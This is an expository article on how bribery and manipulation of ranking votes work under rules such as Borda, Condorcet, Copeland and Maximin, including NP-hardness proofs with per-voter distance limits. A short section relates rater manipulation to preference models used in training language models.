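# Changing the result of a ranking vote by corrupting a few voters, and what this does to preference models

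## Rankings, voting rules and how votes are corrupted

In a ranking vote, each voter orders the same candidates from best to worst, and a fixed rule turns those orderings into one result. For example, a committee may rank job applicants, and developers of language models ask people to rank several answers to the same question. Social choice theory, the field that studies such rules, grew out of an eighteenth-century argument between Jean-Charles de Borda and the Marquis de Condorcet over who ought to win when voters disagree. Computer scientists later asked how hard it is for someone who can alter a few ballots to pick the winner.

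### The rules

A profile is the complete list of rankings that *n* voters submit over *m* candidates. A small profile shows how the main rules work. Four voters submit *a≻b≻c≻d*, where ≻ means "ranked above", and three submit *b≻a≻c≻d*. All seven put *c* third and *d* last, so they disagree only on the order of *a* and *b*.

Under the Borda rule, a candidate earns *m*−1 points for each first place, *m*−2 for each second place, and so on down to 0 for last place, and the highest total wins. Here *a* gets 4×3 + 3×2 = 18 points, *b* gets 17, *c* gets 7 and *d* gets 0. *Voting Methods*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives another way to reach the same totals, which is to add up the votes each candidate gets in head-to-head contests with every rival. Candidate *a* gets 4 votes against *b*, 7 against *c* and 7 against *d*, for a total of 18. A Borda score therefore depends on how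 many votes a candidate gets in each head-to-head contest, not only on whether it wins.

A Condorcet winner is a candidate who beats every other candidate in head-to-head majority comparisons. Here, *a* is a Condorcet winner because it beats *b* by 4 to 3 and the others by 7 to 0. Such a candidate may not exist. If three voters submit *a≻b≻c*, *b≻c≻a* and *c≻a≻b*, then *a* beats *b*, *b* beats *c* and *c* beats *a*, each by 2 to 1.

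Copeland and Maximin always elect a Condorcet winner when there is one and still give a result when there is none. A candidate's Copeland score is the number of rivals it beats, plus a fixed value between 0 and 1 for each rival it ties with. In the example, *a* scores 3, *b* 2, *c* 1 and *d* 0. A candidate's Maximin score is the fewest votes it gets against any one rival: 4 for *a*, 3 for *b*, and 0 for *c* and *d*. Some authors compute Maximin from margins (votes for minus votes against) instead. When every voter ranks every candidate, the margin is twice the votes for minus *n*, so the winner is the same.

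The Kemeny ranking orders all the candidates rather than picking a single winner. It is the ranking with the smallest total distance to the submitted rankings, where the distance between two rankings is the number of pairs they order differently. For the seven voters it is *a≻b≻c≻d*, with a total distance of 3, because three voters each disagree with it about one pair. The ranking *b≻a≻c≻d* has a total distance of 4.

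These rules can pick different winners even when no votes are corrupted. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example with 21 voters in which one candidate beats each of its three rivals head to head, by 13 to 8, 14 to 7 and 11 to 10, but loses under Borda, 38 points to 44. The Borda winner is the rival that lost by one vote. All 21 voters rank it above the weakest candidate, which earns it more points than it loses through the narrow defeat. Theorists still disagree about which of the two should win. The choice of rule also matters to an attacker, because corrupting a single ballot may change the result under one rule but not under another.

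### Who changes the ballots, and why

In bribery, an outsider chooses which voters to corrupt and what they submit. Bribery in this sense need not involve money. *How Hard Is Bribery with Distance Restrictions?* (Yang, Shrestha and Guo, 2016) includes a candidate who wins voters over by campaigning, as well as someone who bribes officials to gain access to ballots already cast. In manipulation, voters misreport their own rankings to get a result they prefer. The term implies no wrongdoing in this literature, and it also covers supporters of a third party with no chance of winning who vote for the lesser evil.

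A briber can choose the voters whose ballots matter most, whether or not those voters like the outcome. A manipulator can change only her own ballot, or those of a few allies, and has no reason to do so unless she prefers the new winner.

Random errors, such as misreading the list or tossing a coin between two candidates that seem equally good, tend to cancel. Condorcet's jury theorem shows this for two options, one of which is correct. If voters judge independently and each is right with probability above one half, the probability that the majority is right approaches one as the group grows. Deliberate corruption breaks the assumption of independence because the false ballots all favor the same outcome. With more than two candidates, statisticians often describe honest error with the Mallows model, in which a ranking is less likely the further it is from one central ranking.

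An attack is constructive if the attacker wants a particular candidate to win, and destructive if the attacker wants to stop a particular candidate from winning. The destructive aim is usually less demanding, since any rival can win instead. If the rule elects only Condorcet winners, the attacker can also succeed by creating a tie or a majority cycle that leaves the vote with no winner.

### How far a ballot moves

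The earliest models of bribery let a corrupted voter submit any ranking. Yang and colleagues doubt that real voters would agree to that. If ballots are public, a voter who reverses her ranking risks her reputation, while a small change can pass for her real opinion. *Local Distance Constrained Bribery in Voting* (Dey, 2019) quotes earlier work by Obraztsova and Elkind, who add that a voter with ethical qualms may be more willing to lie if the lie moves only a few candidates. A fixed price per swap does not capture this reluctance. Dey gives the example of a voter who charges the same for one swap or two but refuses to reverse her ranking of three candidates, which would take three swaps.

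Hence the distance limit, the largest distance that a corrupted ranking may lie from the original. It applies to each corrupted voter separately and is a different quantity from *k*, the largest number of voters the attacker may corrupt. What a given limit permits depends on how one measures distance, and four measures recur in this literature:

- The Kendall tau distance, or swap distance, is the number of pairs that the two rankings order differently. It equals the smallest number of swaps of neighbouring candidates that turns one ranking into the other.
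- The Hamming distance is the number of positions at which the two rankings have different candidates.
- The footrule distance is the sum, over all candidates, of the number of places each one has moved.
- The maximum displacement distance is the number of places moved by the candidate that moved furthest.

The measures can disagree sharply, as some changes to the ballot *a≻b≻c≻d* show.

| New ballot | Kendall tau | Hamming | Footrule | Maximum displacement |
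|---|---|---|---|---|
| *b≻a≻c≻d* | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| *b≻a≻d≻c* | 2 | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| *d≻a≻b≻c* | 3 | 4 | 6 | 3 |
| *d≻b≻c≻a* | 5 | 2 | 6 | 3 |

On a ballot of four candidates, swapping first and last place counts the same as swapping two neighbours by the Hamming distance, but five times as much by Kendall tau. Maximum displacement measures only the furthest that any candidate moves, not how many move. A voter can swap first with second, third with fourth and so on down a long ballot, and the distance is still 1. The footrule distance tracks Kendall tau more closely, since it is never smaller and never more than twice as large.

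### One corrupted voter out of seven

In the earlier example, four voters rank *a≻b≻c≻d* and three rank *b≻a≻c≻d*. If one of the three instead submits *b≻c≻d≻a*, her favourite stays on top and *a* drops from second place to last. The new ballot is at Kendall tau distance 2 from the old one, Hamming distance 3, footrule distance 4 and maximum displacement 2. Candidate *a* loses two Borda points, so *b* wins by 17 to 16.

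The result does not change under the other rules. This voter already ranked *b* above *a*, so *a* still beats *b* by 4 to 3, and its margins over *c* and *d* shrink only to 6 to 1. It remains the Condorcet, Copeland and Maximin winner, and the Kemeny ranking stays the same. Even if all three of *b*'s supporters lied, *a* would still win however they lied, because the other four voters put *a* first and so it wins every comparison by at least 4 to 3.

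Suppose instead that one of those four swaps *a* and *b*, which changes the ranking by a Kendall tau distance of 1. Then *b* beats *a* by 4 to 3, and the winner under every rule changes to *b*.

| | Original ballots | A supporter of *b* moves *a* to last place | A supporter of *a* swaps *a* and *b* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Borda scores (*a*, *b*, *c*, *d*) | 18, 17, 7, 0 | 16, 17, 8, 1 | 17, 18, 7, 0 |
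| *a* against *b* | 4 to 3 | 4 to 3 | 3 to 4 |
| Copeland scores of *a* and *b* | 3, 2 | 3, 2 | 2, 3 |
| Maximin scores of *a* and *b* | 4, 3 | 4, 3 | 3, 4 |
| Kemeny ranking | *a≻b≻c≻d* | *a≻b≻c≻d* | *b≻a≻c≻d* |

So the shorter move changed more results. Both attacks corrupt one voter out of seven, but they corrupt different voters. How vulnerable a rule is depends on which voters are corrupted as well as how many. An attacker who wants to overturn *a*'s majority over *b* needs a voter who ranks *a* above *b*, while overturning *a*'s lead under Borda can be done with any voter who doesn't already rank *a* last.

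The distance limit and the treatment of ties also matter. With a Kendall tau limit of 1, the supporter of *b* could move *a* down only one place, and Borda would end in a tie at 17. The attack then fails if the attacker's candidate must win alone, but succeeds if a shared first place is enough. Yang and colleagues study both conventions.

The two corrupted ballots also probably have different causes. A supporter of *b* gains by moving *a* to the bottom, so she might do it unprompted. The supporter of *a* who swaps her top two makes the candidate she likes less win, which suggests a bribe, tampering or a mistake.

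### Can a rule rule out lying?

This particular lie did not work on Copeland and Maximin, but others might. *Barriers to Manipulation in Voting* (Conitzer and Walsh, 2016) states the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem for every rule that always picks exactly one winner from three or more candidates and lets voters hold any preferences. Any such rule must make one fixed voter a dictator, bar some candidate from ever winning, or leave at least one profile in which a voter gains by misreporting.

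A procedure is strategyproof if nobody can ever gain by misreporting their preferences. One way around the theorem is to restrict the preferences voters can have. If the candidates lie along a line (tax rates, say) and every voter likes them less the further they are from her favourite on either side, then choosing the median voter's favourite is strategyproof, but no rule can force voters to have such preferences. Another way is to choose the winner partly by chance, but Gibbard later proved that, with unrestricted preferences, a strategyproof lottery can only mix rules in which at most one ballot counts with rules in which at most two candidates can win.

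Nor is strategyproofness a defence against bribery. A dictatorship is strategyproof, and a briber who faces one needs to corrupt a single voter.

### How hard the attack is to find

Since no acceptable rule makes lying pointless in every case, researchers have asked whether a rule might at least make a successful lie hard to work out. Conitzer and Walsh trace the idea to a 1989 paper by Bartholdi and co-authors. "Hard" here means NP-hard, a term that depends on the idea of polynomial time. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if the number of steps it takes grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the input, which in a vote means the numbers of candidates and voters. Trying every possible ballot takes longer than that, because *m* candidates allow *m*! rankings, which is 24 for four candidates and more than 3.6 million for ten. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm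 for it would give one for every problem whose proposed solutions a computer can check in polynomial time. Nobody has found a polynomial-time algorithm for any NP-hard problem, and few expect to. The usual way to prove that a problem is NP-hard is to show that a known NP-hard problem can be translated into it. Yang and colleagues start from a puzzle known to be NP-hard, in which one must pick groups of three from a list so that every item appears in exactly one chosen group. They then construct votes in which the bribery succeeds exactly when the puzzle has a solution.

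Small changes to the problem can determine whether it is easy or NP-hard. It is easy for a single manipulator under Borda, Copeland or Maximin. She puts her candidate first, then fills each lower place in turn with anyone who would not overtake that candidate from there. In the seven-voter example, without the ballot of *b*'s supporter, *a* has 16 points, *c* has 6 and *d* has none. Ranking *b* first brings *b* to 17. Second place is worth 2 points, which would put *a* ahead of *b*, so she gives it to *c*. Third place would bring *a* level with *b*, so she puts *d* there and *a* last, which gives the ballot *b≻c≻d≻a* from the example. Under Borda, the problem becomes NP-hard when two manipulators must coordinate their ballots.

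NP-hardness may give little protection in practice, because it describes only the worst case, and the votes that defeat every fast algorithm may be odd ones that no attacker would meet. Conitzer and Walsh cite experiments on instant-runoff voting, which repeatedly eliminates the candidate with the fewest first places. Manipulating it is NP-hard even for one voter, but an algorithm often found the manipulation quickly with hundreds of candidates. The proofs also need the number of candidates to grow without bound. With four candidates, two manipulators whose ballots count equally have only 300 combinations of ballots to try. The standard model also assumes that the attacker knows everyone else's ballot. Real attackers seldom do, which makes manipulation harder for them. Researchers defend the assumption by arguing that a problem that is hard with full knowledge does not become easier with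 less.

### Why the question arises for preference models

Developers train a preference model on human comparisons so that it can score another AI system's outputs. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues describe the usual procedure in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024). People choose the better of two responses to a prompt, or rank a larger set, and developers fit a reward model to those judgements. They commonly use the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance that people prefer one response to another depends on the difference between the responses' scores. Reinforcement learning then trains the language model to produce responses that score well. When people disagree, fitting one model to all their judgements aggregates their preferences, even if nobody deliberately chose a voting rule. According to Conitzer and colleagues, some standard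 methods implicitly use Borda, the only rule above under which a supporter of *b* could change the result by moving *a* to the bottom. They also show how an evaluator can manipulate numerical ratings. If she thinks a response deserves 3 and expects two others to give it 6, she can report 0 and lower the average from 5 to 4, closer to her own view, though the median would stay at 6. The parallel with voting is looser in the basic procedure they describe, because only one person ranks the responses to each prompt. Different people's judgements may therefore never cover the same candidates, and a corrupted ranking affects other prompts only through what the model generalises from it.

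## Hardness proofs when each bribed voter may move only a little

A distance limit leaves a briber few options on each ballot. With ten candidates, only 208 of the millions of other possible rankings lie within a Kendall tau distance of 3 from the voter's own. Bribery usually remains hard to plan, though, because the briber must still choose the right combination of voters. Yang and colleagues found that, for every rule they studied, electing a chosen candidate is NP-hard with a limit of 3 or 4 swaps per voter.

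### The problem and the results

An instance of the problem consists of a profile, a candidate *p* and a number *k*. In the constructive version, *p* does not initially win, and the task is to decide whether a briber can make *p* win by replacing at most *k* of the rankings, each with one at distance at most *d* from the original. In the destructive version, *p* initially wins and the briber wants to prevent that. The limit *d* is part of the problem's definition, not its input, so bribery at *d* = 3 and at *d* = 4 are different problems. Proving one hard does not prove the other hard, because a looser limit may allow attacks that the proof relied on excluding.

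Yang and colleagues study Borda, Maximin, Copeland with every possible value for a tie, and a rule they call Condorcet, which elects the Condorcet winner if there is one and nobody otherwise. They analyze each rule both with and without counting a shared first place as a win. (For the Condorcet rule, counting it means that *p* only has to beat or tie every rival.) When only a sole winner counts, electing *p* is harder, but stopping *p* is easier because a rival only has to draw level.

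In the table, "easy" means that a polynomial-time algorithm exists, "hard" means NP-hard, and "open" means that the 2016 paper settles neither.

| Rule | Aim | Kendall tau 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 or more | Hamming 2 | 3 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Borda | elect *p* | easy (disputed) | open | hard | hard | hard | open | open |
| Condorcet | elect *p* | easy | easy | hard | hard | hard | hard | open |
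| Copeland | elect *p* | open | open | hard | hard | hard | hard | open |
| Maximin | elect *p* | open | open | open | hard | hard | hard | open |
| Borda | stop *p* | easy | easy | easy | easy | easy | easy | easy |
| Condorcet | stop *p* | easy | easy | easy | easy | easy | easy | easy |
| Copeland | stop *p* | open | open | partly open | partly open | hard | hard | open |
| Maximin | stop *p* | easy | open | open | hard | hard | hard | open |

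Yang and colleagues list constructive Borda at *d* = 1 as easy but give no proof, and Dey later reported a hardness result that conflicts with it. Destructive Copeland at distances 3 and 4 is hard if the briber must push *p* out of first place entirely, but it is open whether the problem is hard when a tie for first is enough. The theorem on Maximin under Hamming distance lists the destructive problem twice. One mention was evidently meant to be the constructive problem, which the paper's conclusion also counts as hard. The table's Hamming columns start at 2 because two rankings of the same candidates cannot differ in exactly one position.

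The conference paper also omits several proofs for lack of space, including those for Maximin. Yang's doctoral dissertation, *A Deep Exploration of the Complexity Border of Strategic Voting Problems* (2015), already had a chapter on the problem, with tables of the head-to-head results in the Maximin constructions. The open cells show which cases were unresolved in 2016, before the journal version, *On the complexity of bribery with distance restrictions* (Yang, Shrestha and Guo, 2019).

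"Easy" refers to the search for an attack, not to how often attacks succeed. A briber limited to one swap per voter can do less than one limited to three, and a fast algorithm will often show that she cannot win. For the largest values of *d*, the pattern matches what was already known for bribery without a distance limit. The paper's contribution is to show how small *d* can be before the hardness disappears, and the result is clearest for the Condorcet rule.

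### Why two swaps are easy to plan

A briber who wants *p* to be the Condorcet winner can help only by moving *p* up a ballot, since swapping two other candidates changes none of *p*'s head-to-head contests. With a Kendall tau limit of *d*, *p* can pass the *d* candidates immediately above it, or all of them if there are fewer than *d*. Each candidate passed loses one vote to *p*.

For each rival *c* that *p* doesn't yet beat, the briber works out how many ballots must change sides, which is the smallest whole number greater than half of *c*'s lead. For example, one ballot is enough if *c* leads 4 to 3, but it takes two if the lead is 5 to 2.

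When *d* = 1, the rest of the problem can be solved by counting. A bribed ballot helps *p* against exactly one rival, the one ranked directly above *p*, so the ballots useful against different rivals do not overlap. The briber takes the required number of useful ballots for each rival, checking that enough exist and that the total is at most *k*.

At *d* = 2 a bribed ballot can help against two rivals at once, and it now matters which ballots go together. Take four rivals and five voters:

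| Voter | Ballot | Rivals that *p* can pass |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | *a≻b≻p≻c≻d* | *a* and *b* |
| 2 | *b≻c≻p≻a≻d* | *b* and *c* |
| 3 | *c≻d≻p≻a≻b* | *c* and *d* |
| 4 | *a≻d≻p≻b≻c* | *a* and *d* |
| 5 | *a≻b≻c≻d≻p* | *c* and *d* |

Every rival beats *p* by 3 to 2, so *p* must pass each of them on at least one bribed ballot. Suppose the briber can bribe two voters. If she picks voters 1 and 2, *p* passes *b* twice, though once is enough, and never passes *d*. If she picks voters 1 and 3, *p* passes each of the four rivals once and beats them all by 3 to 2.

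Yang and colleagues turn this into a graph problem. They draw a point for each rival that *p* has yet to beat, and for each ballot an edge joining the two rivals that *p* can pass on it. In the example, the edges form a square with one side doubled, because *p* can pass the same two rivals on the ballots of voters 3 and 5. If only one of the two rivals on a ballot still needs beating, the edge joins that rival to an extra point that needs no edges. Choosing whom to bribe then means choosing at most *k* edges so that each rival's point touches at least as many of them as the number of ballots on which *p* must pass that rival. This is an edge cover problem, which can be solved in polynomial time even when some points need several edges.

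When every rival needs just one ballot, the briber can find the fewest bribes without checking every selection, even though a large vote has a huge number of them. She saves a bribe each time one edge serves two rivals that no other chosen edge serves. So she finds the largest possible set of edges that share no points, known as a maximum matching, and then adds one edge for each rival left over. If a matching can be made larger, the graph contains a path that begins and ends at unmatched points and whose edges are alternately outside and inside the matching. Replacing the inside edges on that path with the outside ones adds one more pair. Computer scientists have known how to find such paths quickly since the 1960s, so the briber can repeat this step until the matching is as large as possible.

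### Why three swaps are hard to plan

With a limit of 3, a bribed ballot can move *p* past three rivals. An edge joins only two points, so the graph no longer describes the bribery problem. The briber now has to choose from overlapping groups of three. This is exact cover by 3-sets, the NP-hard problem from which Yang and colleagues start their proof. A solution consists of *k* sets that together contain each of 3*k* items exactly once. The problem remains NP-hard when every item appears in exactly three of the listed sets.

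In an example with *k* = 2, the items are 1 to 6 and the sets are 123, 456, 124, 356, 135 and 246. Each item appears in three sets. The construction has one candidate for each item (*c1* to *c6*), the briber's candidate *p*, and three dummy candidates (*y1* to *y3*). Each set gives one voter, who ranks the set's three candidates first, then *p*, then the other three item candidates, then the dummies. One more voter ranks *p* last.

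| Voter | Above *p* | Below *p* |
|---|---|---|
| 123 | *c1≻c2≻c3* | *c4≻c5≻c6≻y1≻y2≻y3* |
| 456 | *c4≻c5≻c6* | *c1≻c2≻c3≻y1≻y2≻y3* |
| 124 | *c1≻c2≻c4* | *c3≻c5≻c6≻y1≻y2≻y3* |
| 356 | *c3≻c5≻c6* | *c1≻c2≻c4≻y1≻y2≻y3* |
| 135 | *c1≻c3≻c5* | *c2≻c4≻c6≻y1≻y2≻y3* |
| 246 | *c2≻c4≻c6* | *c1≻c3≻c5≻y1≻y2≻y3* |
| extra | *c1≻c2≻c3≻c4≻c5≻c6≻y1≻y2≻y3* | nobody |

Three voters (123, 124 and 135) rank *c1* above *p* because their sets include *c1*, and so does the extra voter. The other three rank *p* higher, so *p* loses to *c1* by 3 to 4. It loses to each of *c2* to *c6* by the same score and beats each dummy by 6 to 1.

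The briber pays voters 123 and 456, and both move *p* up three places to the top. This gains *p* a vote against *c1*, *c2* and *c3* on one ballot and against *c4*, *c5* and *c6* on the other. All six contests change from 3–4 to 4–3, so *p* becomes the Condorcet winner.

Bribing voters 123 and 124 would not have worked, because *p* would have passed *c1* and *c2* twice and still lost to *c5* and *c6*. Bribing the extra voter does not help either. The proof places three dummies directly above *p* in that vote to prevent this, so three swaps only move *p* past the dummies, which it already beats, and leave it directly below *c6*.

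Two bribed ballots can take *p* past at most six candidates, counting repeats, and *p* must pass six, so the two sets must not overlap. The same argument works at any size. Suppose there are 3*k* rivals, each leading *p* by a single vote, and *k* bribes that each take *p* past three rivals. Bribing voters then elects *p* if and only if their sets form an exact cover. The profile has only 3*k* + 4 candidates and 6*k* − 5 voters, so it is quick to write down from the list of sets. A fast method for planning the bribery would therefore solve the puzzle quickly too.

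With seven ballots, the attack is easy to find. The briber has 15 ways to choose two of the six set voters, and three of them work: 123 with 456, 124 with 356, and 135 with 246. Hardness concerns what happens as the instances grow. At *k* = 10 there are about 30 million ways to choose ten voters out of thirty, and at *k* = 100 there are more than 10⁸¹ ways to choose a hundred out of three hundred. A large vote at *d* = 2 offers just as many selections, so their number alone does not make the problem hard. Matching algorithms solve the problem for pairs without checking every selection, but nobody has found a comparable method for triples.

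The hardness proof also needs the number of bribes, *k*, to grow with the electorate. If *k* stayed at two, the briber could try every permitted change to the ballots of every pair of voters in polynomial time, provided *d* is fixed. In this construction, she changes about one ballot in six when the electorate is large. The result therefore does not protect against someone who can bribe only two or three voters, although such a person may well find that no attack exists.

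For *d* = 4 the construction needs an adjustment, because four swaps would take *p* past the dummies on the extra voter's ballot and then past *c6*. Yang and colleagues add a fourth dummy and start from the same puzzle with sets of four. For *d* = 5 and above they rely on an older proof for bribery without a limit.

They also point out a connection with a voting method proposed in 1876 by Charles Dodgson (Lewis Carroll). A candidate's Dodgson score is the smallest number of swaps of neighbouring candidates, across all ballots, that would make it the Condorcet winner. Calculating that score is NP-hard. If a briber can elect *p* by changing *k* ballots by at most *d* swaps each, *p*'s Dodgson score is at most *k* times *d*. In the example, the score is exactly 6, one swap past each rival. But the score depends only on the total number of swaps, whereas a distance limit restricts the number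 on each ballot. Although the two problems are closely related, a proof that one is hard does not by itself show that the other is.

### The same puzzle under other rules

In Yang and colleagues' proof for Borda, *p* starts 3*k* + 1 points behind each of the 3*k* rivals. Moving *p* up three places on a set's ballot gives it 3 points and takes 1 point from each of the three rivals it passes. After *k* such bribes *p* has gained 3*k* points, so it draws level with a rival only if that rival has lost a point. To catch all of them, *p* must therefore pass every rival, which means the sets form an exact cover. With *k* = 2, *p* starts 7 points behind and gains 6, so each of the six rivals must lose a point.

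The proof for Borda needs one more step than the proof for Condorcet because a briber can also narrow the gap between *p* and a rival by moving the rival down on a ballot where *p* does not move. Yang and colleagues show that this wastes swaps, since moving a rival down one place narrows the gap to that rival alone, while moving *p* up one place narrows the gap to every rival. They leave open whether Borda is hard at *d* = 2, where Condorcet is easy.

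The construction for Copeland adds a candidate *w* who beats everyone except *p*. Each ballot has enough dummy candidates between *w* and its closest rivals that no bribed voter can reverse any of those wins within the limit, so *w*'s score stays one short of the maximum. To finish alone in first place, *p* must then beat every other candidate, so the Copeland problem becomes the Condorcet problem again.

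Under Hamming distance the proofs already work at *d* = 2, the smallest possible change, which allows one exchange of two candidates, however far apart they are. In the Copeland construction for this distance, the set voters rank the current winner *q* first, then the candidates outside their set, then *p*, and the members of their set last. Exchanging *p* and *q* moves *p* above everyone outside the set. Each set therefore contains the rivals that a bribe does not affect, whereas before it contained the ones that a bribe did affect.

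With the six sets used above, the construction has nine voters. *p* trails *q* by 3 to 6 and trails each of *c1* to *c6* by 4 to 5. Bribing two set voters lets *p* beat *q* by 5 to 4. *p* also gains a vote against every rival that is missing from at least one of the two sets. A rival that belongs to both sets stays ahead, so again the sets must not overlap. Since *p* wins here only by beating everyone, the same nine ballots would also work for the Condorcet rule. The paper states the result for that rule at *d* = 2 but does not print the proof.

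These results are less relevant to small changes of opinion than the number 2 suggests. On each of those set ballots, three candidates stand between *q* and *p*, so exchanging the two already gives a Kendall tau distance of 7, and this distance grows with the number of candidates. If the distance limit is there because voters will not stray far from their real opinion, the Kendall tau results are the relevant ones.

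### Stopping a candidate

Electing *p* is hard with these seven ballots, but stopping the current winner is very easy. *c1* starts as the Condorcet winner and beats *p* by 4 to 3. If the briber pays voter 123 to move *p* to the top, which takes three swaps, *p* beats *c1*. That one bribe is enough to stop *c1*, even though *p* still loses to *c4*, *c5* and *c6*. In the larger versions too, the briber must find *k* sets that form an exact cover to elect *p*, but needs only one voter whose set contains *c1* to stop *c1*.

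In the general method, which Yang and colleagues set out for Hamming distance, the briber tries each of the *m* − 1 rivals in turn as the one who will spoil the win. For the Condorcet rule, she checks only the head-to-head contest between the winner and that rival. Under a Hamming limit of 2, any ballot with the winner above the rival is useful, because the voter can swap the two. Under a Kendall tau limit of *d*, a ballot is useful only if the rival is at most *d* places below the winner. If there are fewer useful ballots than she needs, she moves on to the next rival.

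Borda works in a similar way, with points instead of wins. After choosing the rival, the briber works out how far each ballot could reduce the winner's lead over that rival, then bribes the voters whose ballots could reduce it most. Under a Hamming limit of 2, she needs to consider only three exchanges on each ballot: the rival with whoever is first, the winner with whoever is last, or the winner with the rival. With a limit of 4 or more, the voter can put the rival first and the winner last, which reduces the lead as much as possible.

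With Kendall tau the amounts are smaller, but they add up in the same way. Suppose each bribed voter in the earlier example, where *a* led *b* by 18 points to 17, may make two swaps. A voter who ranks *a≻b≻c≻d* can change to *b≻c≻a≻d*, which reduces the lead by 3 points. A voter who ranks *b≻a≻c≻d* can move *a* to the bottom, which reduces it by 2. Either change puts *b* ahead of *a*.

Sorting works here because there is only one gap to close, and each bribed ballot reduces it by a fixed amount, whichever others are bought. The best ballots to buy are always those that reduce it most. When the briber wants to elect *p*, there are many gaps, and a ballot that helps close one may not help close another, so a ballot's value depends on which others she has bought.

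Under Borda, Copeland and Maximin, which always produce a winner, stopping a candidate can't be much harder than electing one. A candidate fails to win alone exactly when some rival does at least as well, so a briber who could quickly decide whether any given rival can reach a share of first place would only have to repeat the calculation for each rival. But stopping a candidate can be just as hard as electing one. Under Copeland, choosing a rival doesn't reduce the problem to one number, because the rival's score depends on its contests with everyone. In the construction with *w*, a briber who wants to push *w* out of first place has to solve the exact cover puzzle, because everyone except *p* loses to *w* whatever she does, and *p* can overtake *w* only by beating every candidate.

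This also explains the partly open cells in the table. If a tie is enough to stop *w*, *p* can lose one contest and still stop *w*. The sets then no longer have to cover everybody, so the proof fails. Yang and colleagues could not repair it for distances 3 and 4. From distance 5, the older proof for unlimited bribery works under both conventions.

Maximin lies in between. Yang and colleagues give an algorithm for stopping *p* at a Kendall tau distance of 1. It needs three guesses, where Borda needs one: a rival *r* whose score will at least equal *p*'s, a candidate *q* against whom *p* will do badly, and a target number of votes. The briber then needs *p* to get no more than the target against *q*, and *r* to get at least the target against every candidate. A single swap can help *r* only against the candidate directly above it on that ballot, so she can handle *r*'s contests one at a time.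 The only conflict is over ballots that could either help *r* or hurt *p*, so she uses the other ballots first and gives *r* only as many of these as it still needs. With looser limits, one ballot can lift *r* past several candidates, so she must again choose between overlapping groups, and by distance 4 the problem is NP-hard.

Baumeister, Hogrebe and Rey (2019), in *Generalized Distance Bribery*, find the same asymmetry in a related model, which limits the total distance over all ballots instead of limiting the distance and number of bribed votes separately. They study scoring rules, which give points by position and include Borda, and in their results stopping a candidate is never harder than electing one.

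Jain and Thakur (2026), in *Bribery's Influence on Ranked Aggregation*, consider a briber who wants to bring the total Kendall tau distance between a particular ranking and the submitted ones down to a given number. They prove that she can plan this in polynomial time. If bribed voters may submit anything and all cost the same, she replaces the rankings furthest from her own with copies of her own. If she pays by the swap, each swap towards her ranking reduces the total by one, so she buys the cheapest. But if she wants her ranking to be a Kemeny ranking, its total distance to the ballots must be no greater than that of any of the *m*! possible rankings. Fitzsimmons and Hemaspaandra had earlier shown that the version in which bribed voters may submit anything is then coNP-complete, so, as with NP-hard problems, nobody expects a polynomial-time algorithm. Part of this difficulty is present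 even without bribery, because checking whether a given ranking is a Kemeny ranking is already coNP-complete, as Jain and Thakur note. A briber may therefore be unable to tell whether she needs to bribe anyone.

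## Other ways to limit the distance, and when the search becomes easy

Yang and colleagues limit both the number of bribed voters and how far each bribed voter's ballot may change. Other researchers limit the change to a single voter's ballot, the change to each ballot, or the total change over all ballots. The same voting rule can be easy to manipulate in one of these models and hard in another. Under Borda, a single voter can quickly find the smallest change to her true ranking that elects her candidate, but a briber who can move every candidate on every ballot by one place faces an NP-hard problem. Two papers give conflicting results for the case where each ballot allows only one swap.

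### The smallest lie for one voter

In *Optimal Manipulation of Voting Rules*, Obraztsova and Elkind (2012) study a single voter who wants candidate *p* to win alone while keeping her vote as close as possible to her true ranking. They suggest she may want to stay close because she fears exposure, feels moral discomfort, or wants to show support for candidates she likes even if they have no chance.

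The usual greedy method for a single manipulator does not find the smallest lie, because it always puts *p* first. Suppose the voter's true ranking is *a≻e≻p≻c≻d*, and *p* and *c* tie for first place under Borda, with everyone else far behind. Swapping *c* with *d* or *p* with *e* is enough to break the tie, but putting *p* first takes two swaps.

For Borda and every other scoring rule, Obraztsova and Elkind give a polynomial-time algorithm. The voter tries *p* in each place on the ballot. Once she has fixed *p*'s place, she knows *p*'s final score, and therefore the highest place each rival can take without reaching that score. That place and every lower one are safe for that rival. She then goes through the rivals in her true order and leaves each one where it is if that place is safe. If not, she moves it down to the nearest free place that is safe, and the rivals she has not yet placed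 move up to fill the gap. Of the successful ballots she finds, she submits the one that needs the fewest swaps.

In the seven-voter example, the greedy method gave *b*'s supporter the ballot *b≻c≻d≻a*, which is two swaps from her true ranking. No smaller lie makes *b* the sole winner. Without her vote, *a* already has 16 points. If she ranks *b* below first, *b* finishes with at most 16 points and cannot win alone. If she ranks *b* first, *b* wins alone only if she ranks *a* last.

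The problem is also easy under the Bucklin rule, which elects the candidate who is among the top ℓ on the most ballots, where ℓ is the smallest number for which some candidate is among the top ℓ on more than half of the ballots. Under Copeland and Maximin, finding the closest successful lie is NP-hard, whether the voter measures distance by swaps, footrule or maximum displacement, although the voter can still find *some* successful lie quickly, as Conitzer and Walsh report. Fixing *p*'s place does not fix its score under these two rules, because the score also depends on which rivals are below it. For swaps and footrule, unless NP-hard problems have fast algorithms, no fast algorithm can guarantee a lie within a constant factor of the shortest distance, because the gap can grow with the logarithm of the number of candidates.

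These hardness results hold only when the distance limit grows with the length of the ballot. If a single voter will make at most three swaps, she can try every ballot within that limit, and this is fast under any rule whose winner is quick to compute.

### When every voter may move

Dey studies the opposite case, where the briber may change every ballot but each new ballot must lie within a fixed distance of the old one. The next table shows the results for electing a chosen candidate. It includes plurality, which elects the candidate with the most first places, veto, which elects the one with the fewest last places, and *k*-approval, which gives a candidate one point for each ballot that ranks them in the top *k*. Here *k* is at least 2 and is not the number of bribes. Simplified Bucklin elects every candidate who is in the top ℓ on more than half of the ballots, regardless of how far above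 half each one is.

| Rule | Swap distance | Footrule | Maximum displacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality, veto | easy at any limit | easy at any limit | easy at any limit |
| *k*-approval, simplified Bucklin | easy at 1, hard at 2 | easy up to 3, hard at 4 | easy at any limit |
| Bucklin, Copeland, Maximin | hard at 1 | hard at 2 | hard at 1 |
| Borda | hard at 1 (disputed) | hard at 2 (disputed) | hard at 1 |

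The footrule column follows the swap column because a footrule distance is always even, and a distance of 2 means one swap of neighbours.

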